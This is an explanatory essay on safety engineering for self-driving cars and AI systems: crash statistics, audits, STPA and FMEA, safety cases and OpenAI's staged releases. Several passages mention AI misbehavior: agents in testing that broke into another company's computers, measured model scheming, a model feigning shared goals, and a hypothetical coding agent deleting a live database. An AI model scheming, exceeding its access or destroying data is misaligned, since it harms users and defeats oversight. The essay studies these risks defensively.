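Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is much stronger. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Up to June 2026 it reported 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury, 82 percent fewer in which an airbag inflated, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death. The last figure represents about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

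| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving only one vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The reduction is smallest for rear-end collisions, possibly because a carefully driven car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

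Several features of the comparison could make Waymo look safer than it is, but none seems large enough to explain the result. The figures for human drivers come from police reports, and Waymo raises the injury figure because it assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. Some Waymo cars also drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt, but the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large, and a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

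The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo would like to compare itself with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. It can partly account for the age of the cars. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers generally and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models.

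*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. One gap is that if a Waymo stopped suddenly and two other cars collided while avoiding it, the crash would not count unless something touched the Waymo. The figures for human drivers have the same gap. Waymo also pools results from many versions of its software, so a good average could hide a bad recent version. Waymo's own researchers did most of the research, but they published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data.

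Crash counts also leave out dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing, when children may be crossing the road. Waymo had updated the software on all the affected cars by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall the next month. But most of the incidents that NHTSA identified happened after the update, according to Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026). On 6 November 2026 the agency opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into why the update had not worked.

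Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA is separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica. The school bus failures are hard to excuse as something Waymo could learn only from experience. Every learner driver has to know the rule on school bus stop signs, so the company could have made it a requirement and tested it thoroughly before carrying passengers.

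### The Cruise collision

In June 2022 Cruise received permission to charge for driverless rides, at first only at night and in parts of San Francisco. In August 2023 the state let Cruise and Waymo run paid services throughout the city at all hours. City officials had objected, partly because driverless cars had got in the way of firefighters. A week after the decision, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

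In March 2023, a Cruise car in the city ran into the back of an articulated bus after its software mispredicted how the bus would move, and the company updated 300 cars. The National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, later cited Cruise's lack of training on such buses as a warning against assuming that a system developed for one setting will work in another.

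On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her before it stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a collision from the side and started to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

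A human driver might also have hit her, but few would have driven on without finding out where she was. Pulling over normally makes a crash scene safer, just as MCAS would have helped a 737 MAX whose nose was actually too high. In both cases the engineers let software take an action that was dangerous if the software misread the situation, and did not make sure that it would detect the error.

Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began meeting officials. A law firm that Cruise hired found that the employees tried to play the full video, but that poor internet connections may have prevented some officials from seeing all of it. The firm also found that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger to the public and misrepresentation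 of the car's safety.

Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide and changed the software in 950 cars. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given NHTSA a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Cruise had not resumed driverless service when General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

The crash is very weak evidence of whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 0.39 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, or about one every 2.6 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven only a few million miles without a driver, and average human drivers would have had about one such crash over that distance. The DMV still had good reasons to act, because it had found a specific hazard that could injure someone again and its permit system depended on companies reporting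 their failures honestly.

### Tesla's updates and recalls

Tesla released a test version of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) to a small group of customers in October 2020. It gradually admitted drivers whose cars had recorded careful driving, and in November 2022 it offered the software to everyone in North America who had paid for it. This resembled a staged release, except that customers supervised the software, a job that trained safety drivers did at Waymo and Cruise.

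Tesla's main protection against software mistakes is a driver who is ready to take over, but drivers tend to pay less attention as the software improves. Researchers call this *automation complacency*. Drivers stay alert when the system makes a dangerous mistake every few minutes, but if it makes one only once a month, they may be looking at a phone when it happens. The name "Full Self-Driving" probably adds to the problem, although Tesla now adds the word "Supervised".

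Tesla can repair its cars with over-the-air software updates, so an American recall may not require a visit to a garage. In December 2023 it recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, did not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out an update with more prominent warnings and a way to suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. In April 2024, after crashes in cars that already had the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked. Digital Trends points out that a high completion rate for such a recall shows only that the company delivered the repair.

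A newer investigation concerns driving in sun glare, fog and dust. In 2021 Tesla began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone, with software meant to detect when the cameras could not see properly. By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which this software may have failed. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed, the software missed common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or warned the driver only immediately before impact.

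Tesla was slow to start fixing the problem. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later and began work on an update the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes Tesla may have under-reported such crashes, because limitations in Tesla's internal data kept the company from identifying them consistently.

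NHTSA has since upgraded this investigation to cover about 3.2 million vehicles. In July 2026 it asked Tesla for information including the miles its cars had driven in each mode, from FSD to fully manual. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) also covers an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. A second investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns reported traffic violations under FSD and covers 2.88 million vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency also began considering a petition in October 2026 alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones.

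Outsiders find it hard to follow these cases. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal crash records with important details blacked out. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted why two of its cars were stationary in live traffic lanes at the time of the crashes. The public cannot read the Dutch regulator's file on FSD either.

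A crash with the software switched on is not necessarily the software's fault. When a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Redactions make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the software was at fault, even in cases where the details would clear Tesla.

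### Comparing the three records

Crashes per mile is a misleading way to rank Waymo and Tesla. Tesla's customers use FSD on freeways and country roads as well as city streets, and they choose when to switch it on. They also prevent crashes by taking over. If drivers had to prevent a crash once every 1,000 miles and succeeded 999 times in 1,000, the cars would crash once every million miles with those drivers and once every 1,000 miles without them. A low crash rate would therefore suggest that the cars are safe with a driver supervising, but it would be weak evidence that they could drive alone.

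Tesla has begun to collect such evidence. In June 2025 it started a taxi service in Austin with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat (Techdirt, *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis*, 2025). By October 2026 NHTSA estimated the robotaxi fleet at 1,000.

Waymo and Cruise are easier to compare because they drove in the same city under the same permits, but Cruise stopped before it had driven far enough for a useful estimate of serious crashes. No one can therefore say whether Waymo's slower expansion made its cars safer than Cruise's. The companies differ more clearly in how much outsiders could learn. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, so other researchers can check its claims. In July 2026, NHTSA was still asking Tesla for mileage by driving mode, almost five years after the agency began investigating Autopilot crashes with stopped emergency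 vehicles.

### The cost of waiting for better cars

A year after the mileage study, Kalra and another RAND researcher, David Groves, asked how many people might die while the public waited for self-driving cars to improve. *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* compared allowing the cars when they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Its model covered 500 scenarios for how soon the cars would arrive, how widely people would use them and how fast they would improve. In the model, early release could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, and waiting never saved more lives in the long term.

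The direction of this result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. If the cars are safer than human drivers from the first day, every mile they drive in place of a person reduces expected deaths. The model also assumes that the cars improve faster once deployed. Its main contribution is to show how many deaths delay could cause, and it is a good argument against demanding perfection.

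But nobody could confirm from deaths alone that a car was 10 percent safer. By a standard approximation, such cars would have to drive about 22 billion miles to give an even chance of detecting the difference with 95 percent confidence. At 4 million miles a week, that would take more than a century. A regulator following the early-release policy would therefore have to rely on other evidence, and if that evidence were wrong, early release could lead to more deaths. The safety benefit would also disappear if the convenience of self-driving cars led people to travel 11 percent further.

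Another objection is that early crashes might turn the public against the technology and delay it for everyone. Cruise's collapse partly supports this worry, but Waymo kept its permits and continued to grow in the same city, so the damage was mainly to Cruise, which had misled its regulators.

Counting injuries partly solves the problem of proof. At the rate Waymo uses for human drivers, 10 million miles would produce about 38 injury crashes. A car that halved the rate would have about 19, and chance would rarely produce so large a difference. A regulator could let a company run a small fleet with safety drivers, then without them, and allow more cars as the injury record improved. A car could still have a fault that rarely causes minor injuries but sometimes kills, such as failing to stop for a train. The company would have to look for such faults before release, because the injury record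 might not reveal them until someone had died.

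## Bringing hazard analysis into AI companies

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies search for faults before release, using methods borrowed from aerospace, medicine and financial auditing. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google. They objected that outside investigators usually examined an AI system only after it had harmed people. They wanted each company to have its own team of auditors, who would check products during development and could recommend abandoning one.

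They took checklists, requirements tracing, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) from aerospace. In FMEA, engineers list how each part can fail, what the effects would be, and how serious they would be. They took the design history file from medical devices, and the auditor's wide access to people and records from finance. Financial auditors had themselves been slow to adapt to new technology. When companies moved their accounts onto computers in the 1950s, auditors kept using manual procedures and audited "around the computer". The need to examine the systems directly grew in the 1970s, after a scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new anti-corruption law pushed companies to build more controls into them.

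### Five stages of an internal audit

The framework has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Raji and colleagues explain them through an imaginary consultancy that has adopted principles of transparency, fairness, safety, responsibility and privacy. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and another wants software to help screen reports of child abuse.

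In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm, while having as little contact with the system as possible. A faulty booth would annoy or exclude some customers, whereas a faulty screening tool could contribute to a child's death or break up a family.

During the mapping stage of an internal audit, auditors find out who is responsible for each part of the product, interview those people and begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). A child abuse screening tool can raise false alarms, which overload staff and may separate families that could have recovered, or miss cases, which may leave a child injured or dead. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, so the company has to make a value judgement about how to balance them. A photo booth triggered by smiles is more likely to fail customers who are autistic or whose culture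 expects a serious face in photographs.

In artifact collection, the auditors gather the documents the developers should have produced. These include a *model card*, which describes a model's intended use and how well it performs for different groups, and a *datasheet*, which describes where the training data came from. If a document is missing, the auditors can make the team write it. In the booth example, the datasheet shows that nearly 78 percent of the people in the training photographs were 45 or younger, which gives the auditors a reason to check how well the booth works for older customers.

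The auditors then test the product, starting with the most serious failures on their list. They show the smile detector pictures chosen to confuse it. They give the screening tool varied family profiles to see whether it has learned to associate race or poverty with abuse. For each risk, they combine the likelihood of failure with its severity.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The consultancy could retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, ask customers for permission before switching it on, and then go ahead. It might delay or cancel the screening tool, because the auditors may doubt that the team can make the repairs such a dangerous use requires.

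Both clients are invented, so the examples explain how an audit would work but are not evidence that it prevents harm. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the process is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which is the opposite of how AI companies usually work. Many software teams use *agile* development, building a product in short cycles and changing their plans as they learn. These teams may never write down a full set of requirements, which leaves an auditor with little to check the product against. Machine learning makes tracing even harder, because changing one data source can alter the model's behaviour everywhere.

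Using the company's own principles as the standard only partly solves this problem. A principle such as fairness doesn't specify how close the error rates for two groups must be, and Raji and colleagues leave such thresholds for others to develop. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share the company's interests, as Boeing's authorised representatives did, and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. They therefore see internal audits as only one part of a wider system of checks that includes external audits.

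### Looking for harmful control actions

Under the framework, auditors look for possible failures, but they still need a systematic way to find them. They could use FMEA or system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, developed STPA with John Thomas. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even if every part of a system works.

Suppose a hotel-booking company gives its programmers an AI coding agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps and runs commands itself. The agent can use both a test database of made-up bookings and the live database of real ones. A programmer has to approve any command that changes data.

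An STPA begins with the *losses* the company wants to prevent, such as permanently losing customers' bookings, exposing their personal details, or being unable to take bookings for hours. The analysts then name the *hazards* that could lead to these losses. One hazard is that the agent is connected to the live database with permission to delete records.

Next the analysts draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. Managers decide what the agent may do. Programmers give it tasks and approve the commands it sends to the database. The database returns results to the agent, which writes a summary for the programmers, while the managers hear only about outages.

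The analysts take each command in the diagram and consider four ways in which it could be harmful.

| Kind of harmful control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Giving a command that causes harm | The agent deletes tables from the live database instead of the test one |
| Not giving a command that is needed | The agent changes the live database without saving a copy first |
| Giving a command at the wrong time | The agent deletes an old table before it has finished copying the bookings to a new one |
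| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The agent stops halfway through converting prices from dollars to cents |

Finally, they look for causes. In the first row, perhaps the two databases have almost identical names, and a settings file from an earlier job still points to the live one. The agent's commands succeed, so it gets no sign that it is in the wrong database. The programmer, who has already approved 60 harmless commands that day, reads "remove old test tables" and approves that one too. The bookings are deleted even though no part of the system has broken.

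To address these causes, the company could rename the databases and show the programmer which one a command will affect. A stronger remedy is to give the agent an account that cannot delete anything from the live database. That restriction would still work whatever mistake the agent or the programmer made, as the Therac-20's independent interlocks did when its software failed.

### Looking for parts that fail

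In an FMEA, the same team would go through the system part by part. For each possible failure, they would rank its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, each from 1 to 10. They multiply the three ranks to get a *risk priority number*, which tells them what to fix first. One row might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part and function | Nightly backup, which copies all bookings |
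| Failure | The copy is incomplete |
| Effect | The company cannot restore lost bookings (severity 9) |
| Cause | The backup disk is full (occurrence 4) |
| Current check | An engineer glances at the "finished" message (detection 7) |
| Risk priority number | 9 × 4 × 7 = 252 |
| Action | Restore a backup to a spare computer every week and count the bookings |

The weekly test would make an incomplete copy much easier to notice. If it improved the detection rank from 7 to 2, the number would fall to 72.

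Multiplying the ranks looks more precise than it is. Ranks show order, like places in a race, so a severity of 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 4. Suppose the agent also misspells the headings in an internal report every day, and hardly anyone notices. The team gives this failure a severity of 3, an occurrence of 10 and a detection rank of 9, for a total of 270, which would put correcting the spelling ahead of fixing the backup.

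Ranking the failures by expected loss would reverse that order. If the backup fails once in 1,000 days, the engineer misses half of those failures, and an unnoticed failure costs $200,000 on average, the expected loss is $100 a day. If each misspelled report costs $10 of somebody's time and people miss nine out of ten of them, the expected loss is $9 a day. A sensible team would therefore deal with every failure of severity 9 or 10, whatever the product of its ratings.

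Teams can also confuse the direction of a scale. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the detection scale as running from least to most likely to be detected, the reverse of usual practice. Multiplying ranks on that scale would give higher priority to failures that are easier to notice.

FMEA is good at exposing weak parts that people take for granted, such as the backup. A team using it could easily miss the deleted tables, because the agent, the database and the approval button all did what their designers intended. STPA helps the team find that kind of accident. It might also lead them to the backup, but it doesn't require them to list every part or estimate how often disks fill up. STPA doesn't rank the dangers either, so a team with a long list has to set its own priorities.

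Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that FMEA is a poor fit for AI because engineers designed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails because of its design, and it will fail every time the same conditions recur. The example supports much of her argument. The booking company can count how often its disks fill up, but it has no similar record for estimating how often the agent will confuse two databases, and that rate may change with the next version of the model. FMEA is still useful for the ordinary equipment around the model, as long as nobody mistakes it for an analysis of the whole system.

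### What practitioners thought

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people whose work at six companies included assessing the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then spent ten minutes discussing how it might apply to AI.

Most participants liked the structure both methods offered. Their own procedures varied from project to project, and they did not share a definition of risk. One product manager said sociologists started from harm while engineers often thought about failure. Participants liked that STPA begins with the people affected and what they could lose. They thought an FMEA would miss much of the social context unless someone supplied it separately.

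Participants also expected practical difficulties. A research scientist said it was very hard to get people to write down a model of a whole machine-learning system, a step the rest of an STPA depends on. Others did not see how to divide a large model into functions for an FMEA, because its abilities are not located in separate parts. Several participants worried about how either method would work for a language model with many uses or no particular use.

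The companies' incentives could be a bigger obstacle than the methods. Product teams earned credit for launches and research teams for publications, and some companies let teams choose whether to have an ethics review. One product manager said the two methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might need to hire a new type of person.

The interviews are good evidence about working conditions, which the participants knew well, but much weaker evidence about the methods. None of the participants was an expert in safety engineering, and they could not complete an analysis in an hour-long interview. People who assess risks for a living may also be unusually receptive to risk-assessment tools. An earlier study of eight practitioners, which Rismani and colleagues cite, concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

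Two years later, in *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three real AI systems: a simple statistical model that Dutch doctors could use to predict sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning system and a text-to-image generator. They found that the main steps worked for all three with a few adaptations, and turned them into a guideline called PHASE for people with no training in system safety. PHASE defines a loss as the violation of anything a stakeholder values, so it can cover psychological harm or unfair treatment as well as injury. It also helps analysts trace each harm to someone able to prevent it. However, the researchers did the case studies themselves, so the results don't show whether a busy product team would do the work equally well.

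Others have proposed adapting *probabilistic risk assessment*, which nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of an accident from the chances of the events leading to it. Suppose that the coding agent connects to the wrong database once in 1,000 tasks, the programmer misses the mistake one time in five, and the backup is unusable one time in 100. If these events are independent, the chance of losing bookings permanently is:

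1/1,000 × 1/5 × 1/100 = 2 in a million tasks

At 500 tasks a day, the company should expect such a loss about once in 1,000 days. This estimate is more meaningful than a product of ranks, but only if the probabilities are roughly right. One scientist in the 2022 study said that for some future risks you can't tell whether the chance is 10 percent or 90 percent. In such cases the calculation can still show which assumption matters most, but its final figure means very little.

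### A product with no fixed use

All these methods require analysts to know how people will use the product. In the booking example, the analysts know who gives the agent its tasks and which records it could destroy. The company that trained the underlying model knows neither, because other customers may use the same model to write essays, summarise medical notes or control a machine.

Khlaaf argues that this makes it intractable to assess the risks of a general-purpose model as such. She borrows a concept from self-driving cars, the *operational design domain*, which is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow. Similarly, aviation authorities approve particular aircraft designs against specific requirements, and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. If a model's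 operating conditions aren't defined, an assessor can't tell when it is operating outside them.

She proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The assessors would record the application, the people involved, how they interact with the system, the groups it might treat unfairly and the assets it could damage. Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar conclusion. Aircraft engineers can analyse hazards and validate safety requirements because they know where their system will operate. The maker of a general-purpose model doesn't know this, so the developers of each application have to do this work.

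This works well for the booking company, which can limit the agent's permissions without understanding how the model works. But it puts much of the burden on customers who can't inspect the model and may not notice when an update changes its behaviour. Each company would also have to discover the same fault separately. The model's maker could help by telling customers which uses it has tested and which failures it has found, much as a supplier of aircraft parts provides test results. Some uses would still have no application developer to analyse them, such as when a member of the public asks a chatbot how to make a poison.

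AI companies and governments have mostly approached the worst dangers differently, by naming a few catastrophic harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and testing whether a model has the capabilities that would make them more likely. Testers only have to find out whether the model could give dangerous help to someone who wanted it, so they don't need to predict every use. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this with how the nuclear industry designs for the worst credible events, such as the largest tsunami that might reach a power station.

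Bloomfield and Rushby object that nobody has explained how AI companies and governments chose their worst cases. Nuclear engineers can cover many possible floods by preparing for the largest credible one. By contrast, an AI model that can't help make a weapon may still give bad medical advice, so passing the most alarming test is little evidence that it is safe in other ways. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that minor harms can become intolerable when millions of people use the same system. They suggest analysing representative applications in detail as well as the extreme cases.

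The two approaches work best together. The model's maker is better placed to test for dangers that exist wherever the model is used, such as an ability to help design a pathogen, which the booking company would never discover. A customer like the booking company is better placed to find dangers that depend on its own equipment and staff, such as a hotel database with a confusing name, which the maker would be unlikely to learn about.

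### How much should "safety" cover?

People who agree on a method may still disagree about which losses belong at the top of the analysis. Safety engineers usually define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) shows how far AI researchers and governments have stretched that definition. The term "concept creep" comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it to describe how the meanings of words for harm gradually widen. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by children against someone weaker, and now includes unkind behaviour between adults at work.

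Fearnley and Habli find that the meaning of "safety" has widened. It now covers new kinds of harm, including discrimination, damage to democracy and human extinction. It also covers milder harm, such as a chatbot making its users anxious or dependent. They do not say whether this is progress overall. A wider definition can draw attention to harms that companies would otherwise ignore, but it also divides the field. After the British government's AI summit in 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

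Khlaaf objects that many AI researchers treat safety as *alignment*, which means making a system pursue the goals and values that people intend. She argues that alignment describes a requirement, and that a system can meet its requirements perfectly and still cause harm, as Facebook did in Myanmar.

A broad definition causes little trouble in hazard analysis as long as the analysts name each loss. A team can look for ways a chatbot might increase loneliness just as it can look for ways an agent might delete bookings, although loneliness is harder to measure. A broad definition becomes a problem when a company announces that its model is "safe" after testing for only one or two kinds of harm.

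### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case can prevent this confusion because it has to state what the system is safe from and under what conditions. British regulators formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers often divide a case into *claims*, *evidence* such as test results, and *arguments* that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

The booking company's main claim might be that its coding agent will not cause the permanent loss of customers' bookings. It could support this with two smaller claims:

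- **The agent cannot delete live bookings.** The evidence is a list of the permissions on its account and a test in which the database refused 200 delete commands. The argument is that the database enforces these permissions itself, whatever the agent tries to do.
- **The company can restore any bookings it loses.** The evidence is a year of successful weekly restoration tests. The argument is that each test used an ordinary backup and recovered every booking.

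Bloomfield and Rushby want people to examine such cases with great suspicion. They recommend writing down each doubt as a *defeater*, which whoever makes the case must refute or accept as a remaining risk. One defeater for the first claim is that the agent could overwrite a booking with blanks, which destroys it without deleting it. Another is that a programmer may have left an administrator's password in a file the agent can read. The 200 refused commands don't rule out either problem. To refute both defeaters, the company would have to restrict overwriting as well and search its files for passwords.

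They also distinguish between what a test measured and what its users want to conclude from it. If the agent deleted nothing in 300 tests, its users still need a reason to conclude that it will not delete anything in the future. By the rule for failure-free testing, 300 clean tests show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 percent, provided the tests resemble real work. The list of permissions is much better evidence, because it shows why the agent cannot delete anything. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough of the right material. That is a stronger argument than a calculation showing that such an explosion is very unlikely.

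### Criticism of current AI safety cases

Safety cases have become popular among people who work on advanced AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies, OpenAI has made its own proposal, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have published sample arguments. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, welcome this interest but think much of the work uses the term "safety case" without following enough of the method.

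Their main criticism is that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. The developer tests the model, finds no sign of a dangerous capability, and argues that it is safe to deploy. In other industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. They use it to record which hazards they found, how they changed the design to remove them, and who accepted the remaining risks. Feakins and colleagues attribute the safety of aircraft to engineering decisions made throughout development rather than to the absence of crashes during testing.

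An AI developer following this advice would have to explain what it did before the final tests. For biological weapons, it might describe which documents it removed from the training data, how it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, what filters it added afterwards, and what it would do if they failed. Feakins and colleagues sketch such a case for two dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. They also criticize how existing cases are constructed. In one sample argument, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two.

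The criticism fairly describes much of this work, but some of the researchers it targets do discuss training, and many of their cases include monitoring after release. Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 proposal influenced much of what followed, chose to focus on deployment and said that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training. Feakins and colleagues reply that the stages of a model's life depend on each other too much to separate.

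Good records of development would help, but they may be weaker evidence of safety for AI than for aircraft. An engineer who chooses a thicker bracket can calculate how much stronger it will be. As Khlaaf points out, the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so a developer who removes dangerous documents from the training data still has to test what the model knows. Feakins and colleagues' example of risk reduction has this limitation. They cite work in which OpenAI and the research group Apollo reduced a model's rate of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of its own goals, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent, but these rates were measured in tests. Even if they held outside the laboratory, a rate of 1 percent would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar situations.

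Bloomfield and Rushby are more worried about the strength of the evidence. They say that current methods, such as *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, give very low confidence. When testers find a problem, developers usually adjust the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". When engineers in other fields can't fully trust a component, they normally surround it with others that limit the damage it can do. None of the company or government frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined mentioned this alternative. They recommend adding a *guard*, a separate program that checks what the AI does and blocks anything dangerous. Because the guard is simpler than the model, engineers can study it much more thoroughly.

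A guard is useful when checking an action is easier than choosing it. A few lines of code can recognise a command to delete a database table, even if nobody understands why the agent issued it. It is much harder to write a program that can tell whether an answer about viruses would help a student or a terrorist, because the same answer might help both. For dangers like this, developers still depend heavily on testing the model itself, and their safety cases can't be much stronger than those tests.

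## How OpenAI learned from releases, and why it paused in 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, agrees that tests before release miss some problems. For years it responded by releasing models in steps, watching how people used them and fixing what went wrong, a policy it calls *iterative deployment*. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into another company's computers. Within three months, OpenAI was arguing that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced models before they continue training them.

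### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, bases the policy on a prediction about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do any mental work a person can. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, developers would learn little about AGI from using today's weaker systems, and could practise for it only by treating those systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a long series of gradually more useful systems. If each model resembles the next, developers can learn from its failures how to make the next one safer, and the public has time to adapt.

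OpenAI had some experience to support this. It began selling access to its language models in June 2020, and about two years later it reported that people often misused them in ways other than those it had feared most. It said deployment had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have. This illustrates Wildavsky's point that nobody can test for a danger they haven't imagined.

OpenAI took a precautionary approach to a few named harms and iterated on the rest. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists a few abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, that require safeguards before release once a model is good enough at them. To be listed, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

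Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, doubted that successive AI models are similar enough for iterative deployment to work well. He told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that the approach works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. A web company can change a payment button this way, but a new AI model may differ from the last one in thousands of ways that nobody chose individually, and some of its abilities may be entirely new.

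### GPT-2 and the argument about caution

OpenAI first tried a staged release with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense, and the company worried that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It published a small version first, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and larger ones in May and August. In August OpenAI said it planned to publish the largest version within months, but that misuse of the August version or research by OpenAI's partners could change that plan. Critics called the danger overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

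Anyone could download and keep each version, so OpenAI could not roll back a release. It therefore limited how capable the published model was, whereas a web company would have limited how many people received it.

When OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 in November, with 1.5 billion parameters, it also described what it had learned. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave the new version's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the one before. Because the gain over the August version seemed small, OpenAI was more willing to release the new one. Other researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but after nine months OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It admitted that it could not know about every threat.

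In its 2025 statement, OpenAI attributed its handling of GPT-2 to its old belief in a sudden leap, which had led it to treat weak systems with "outsized caution". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a version of the sentence that calls the caution "disproportionate".

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected to this account. According to Nolan, he said the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. None of this depended on expecting a sudden leap. He was more concerned about the attitude he saw behind the new account, that people who worry about a model need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" and that without it the company keeps releasing.

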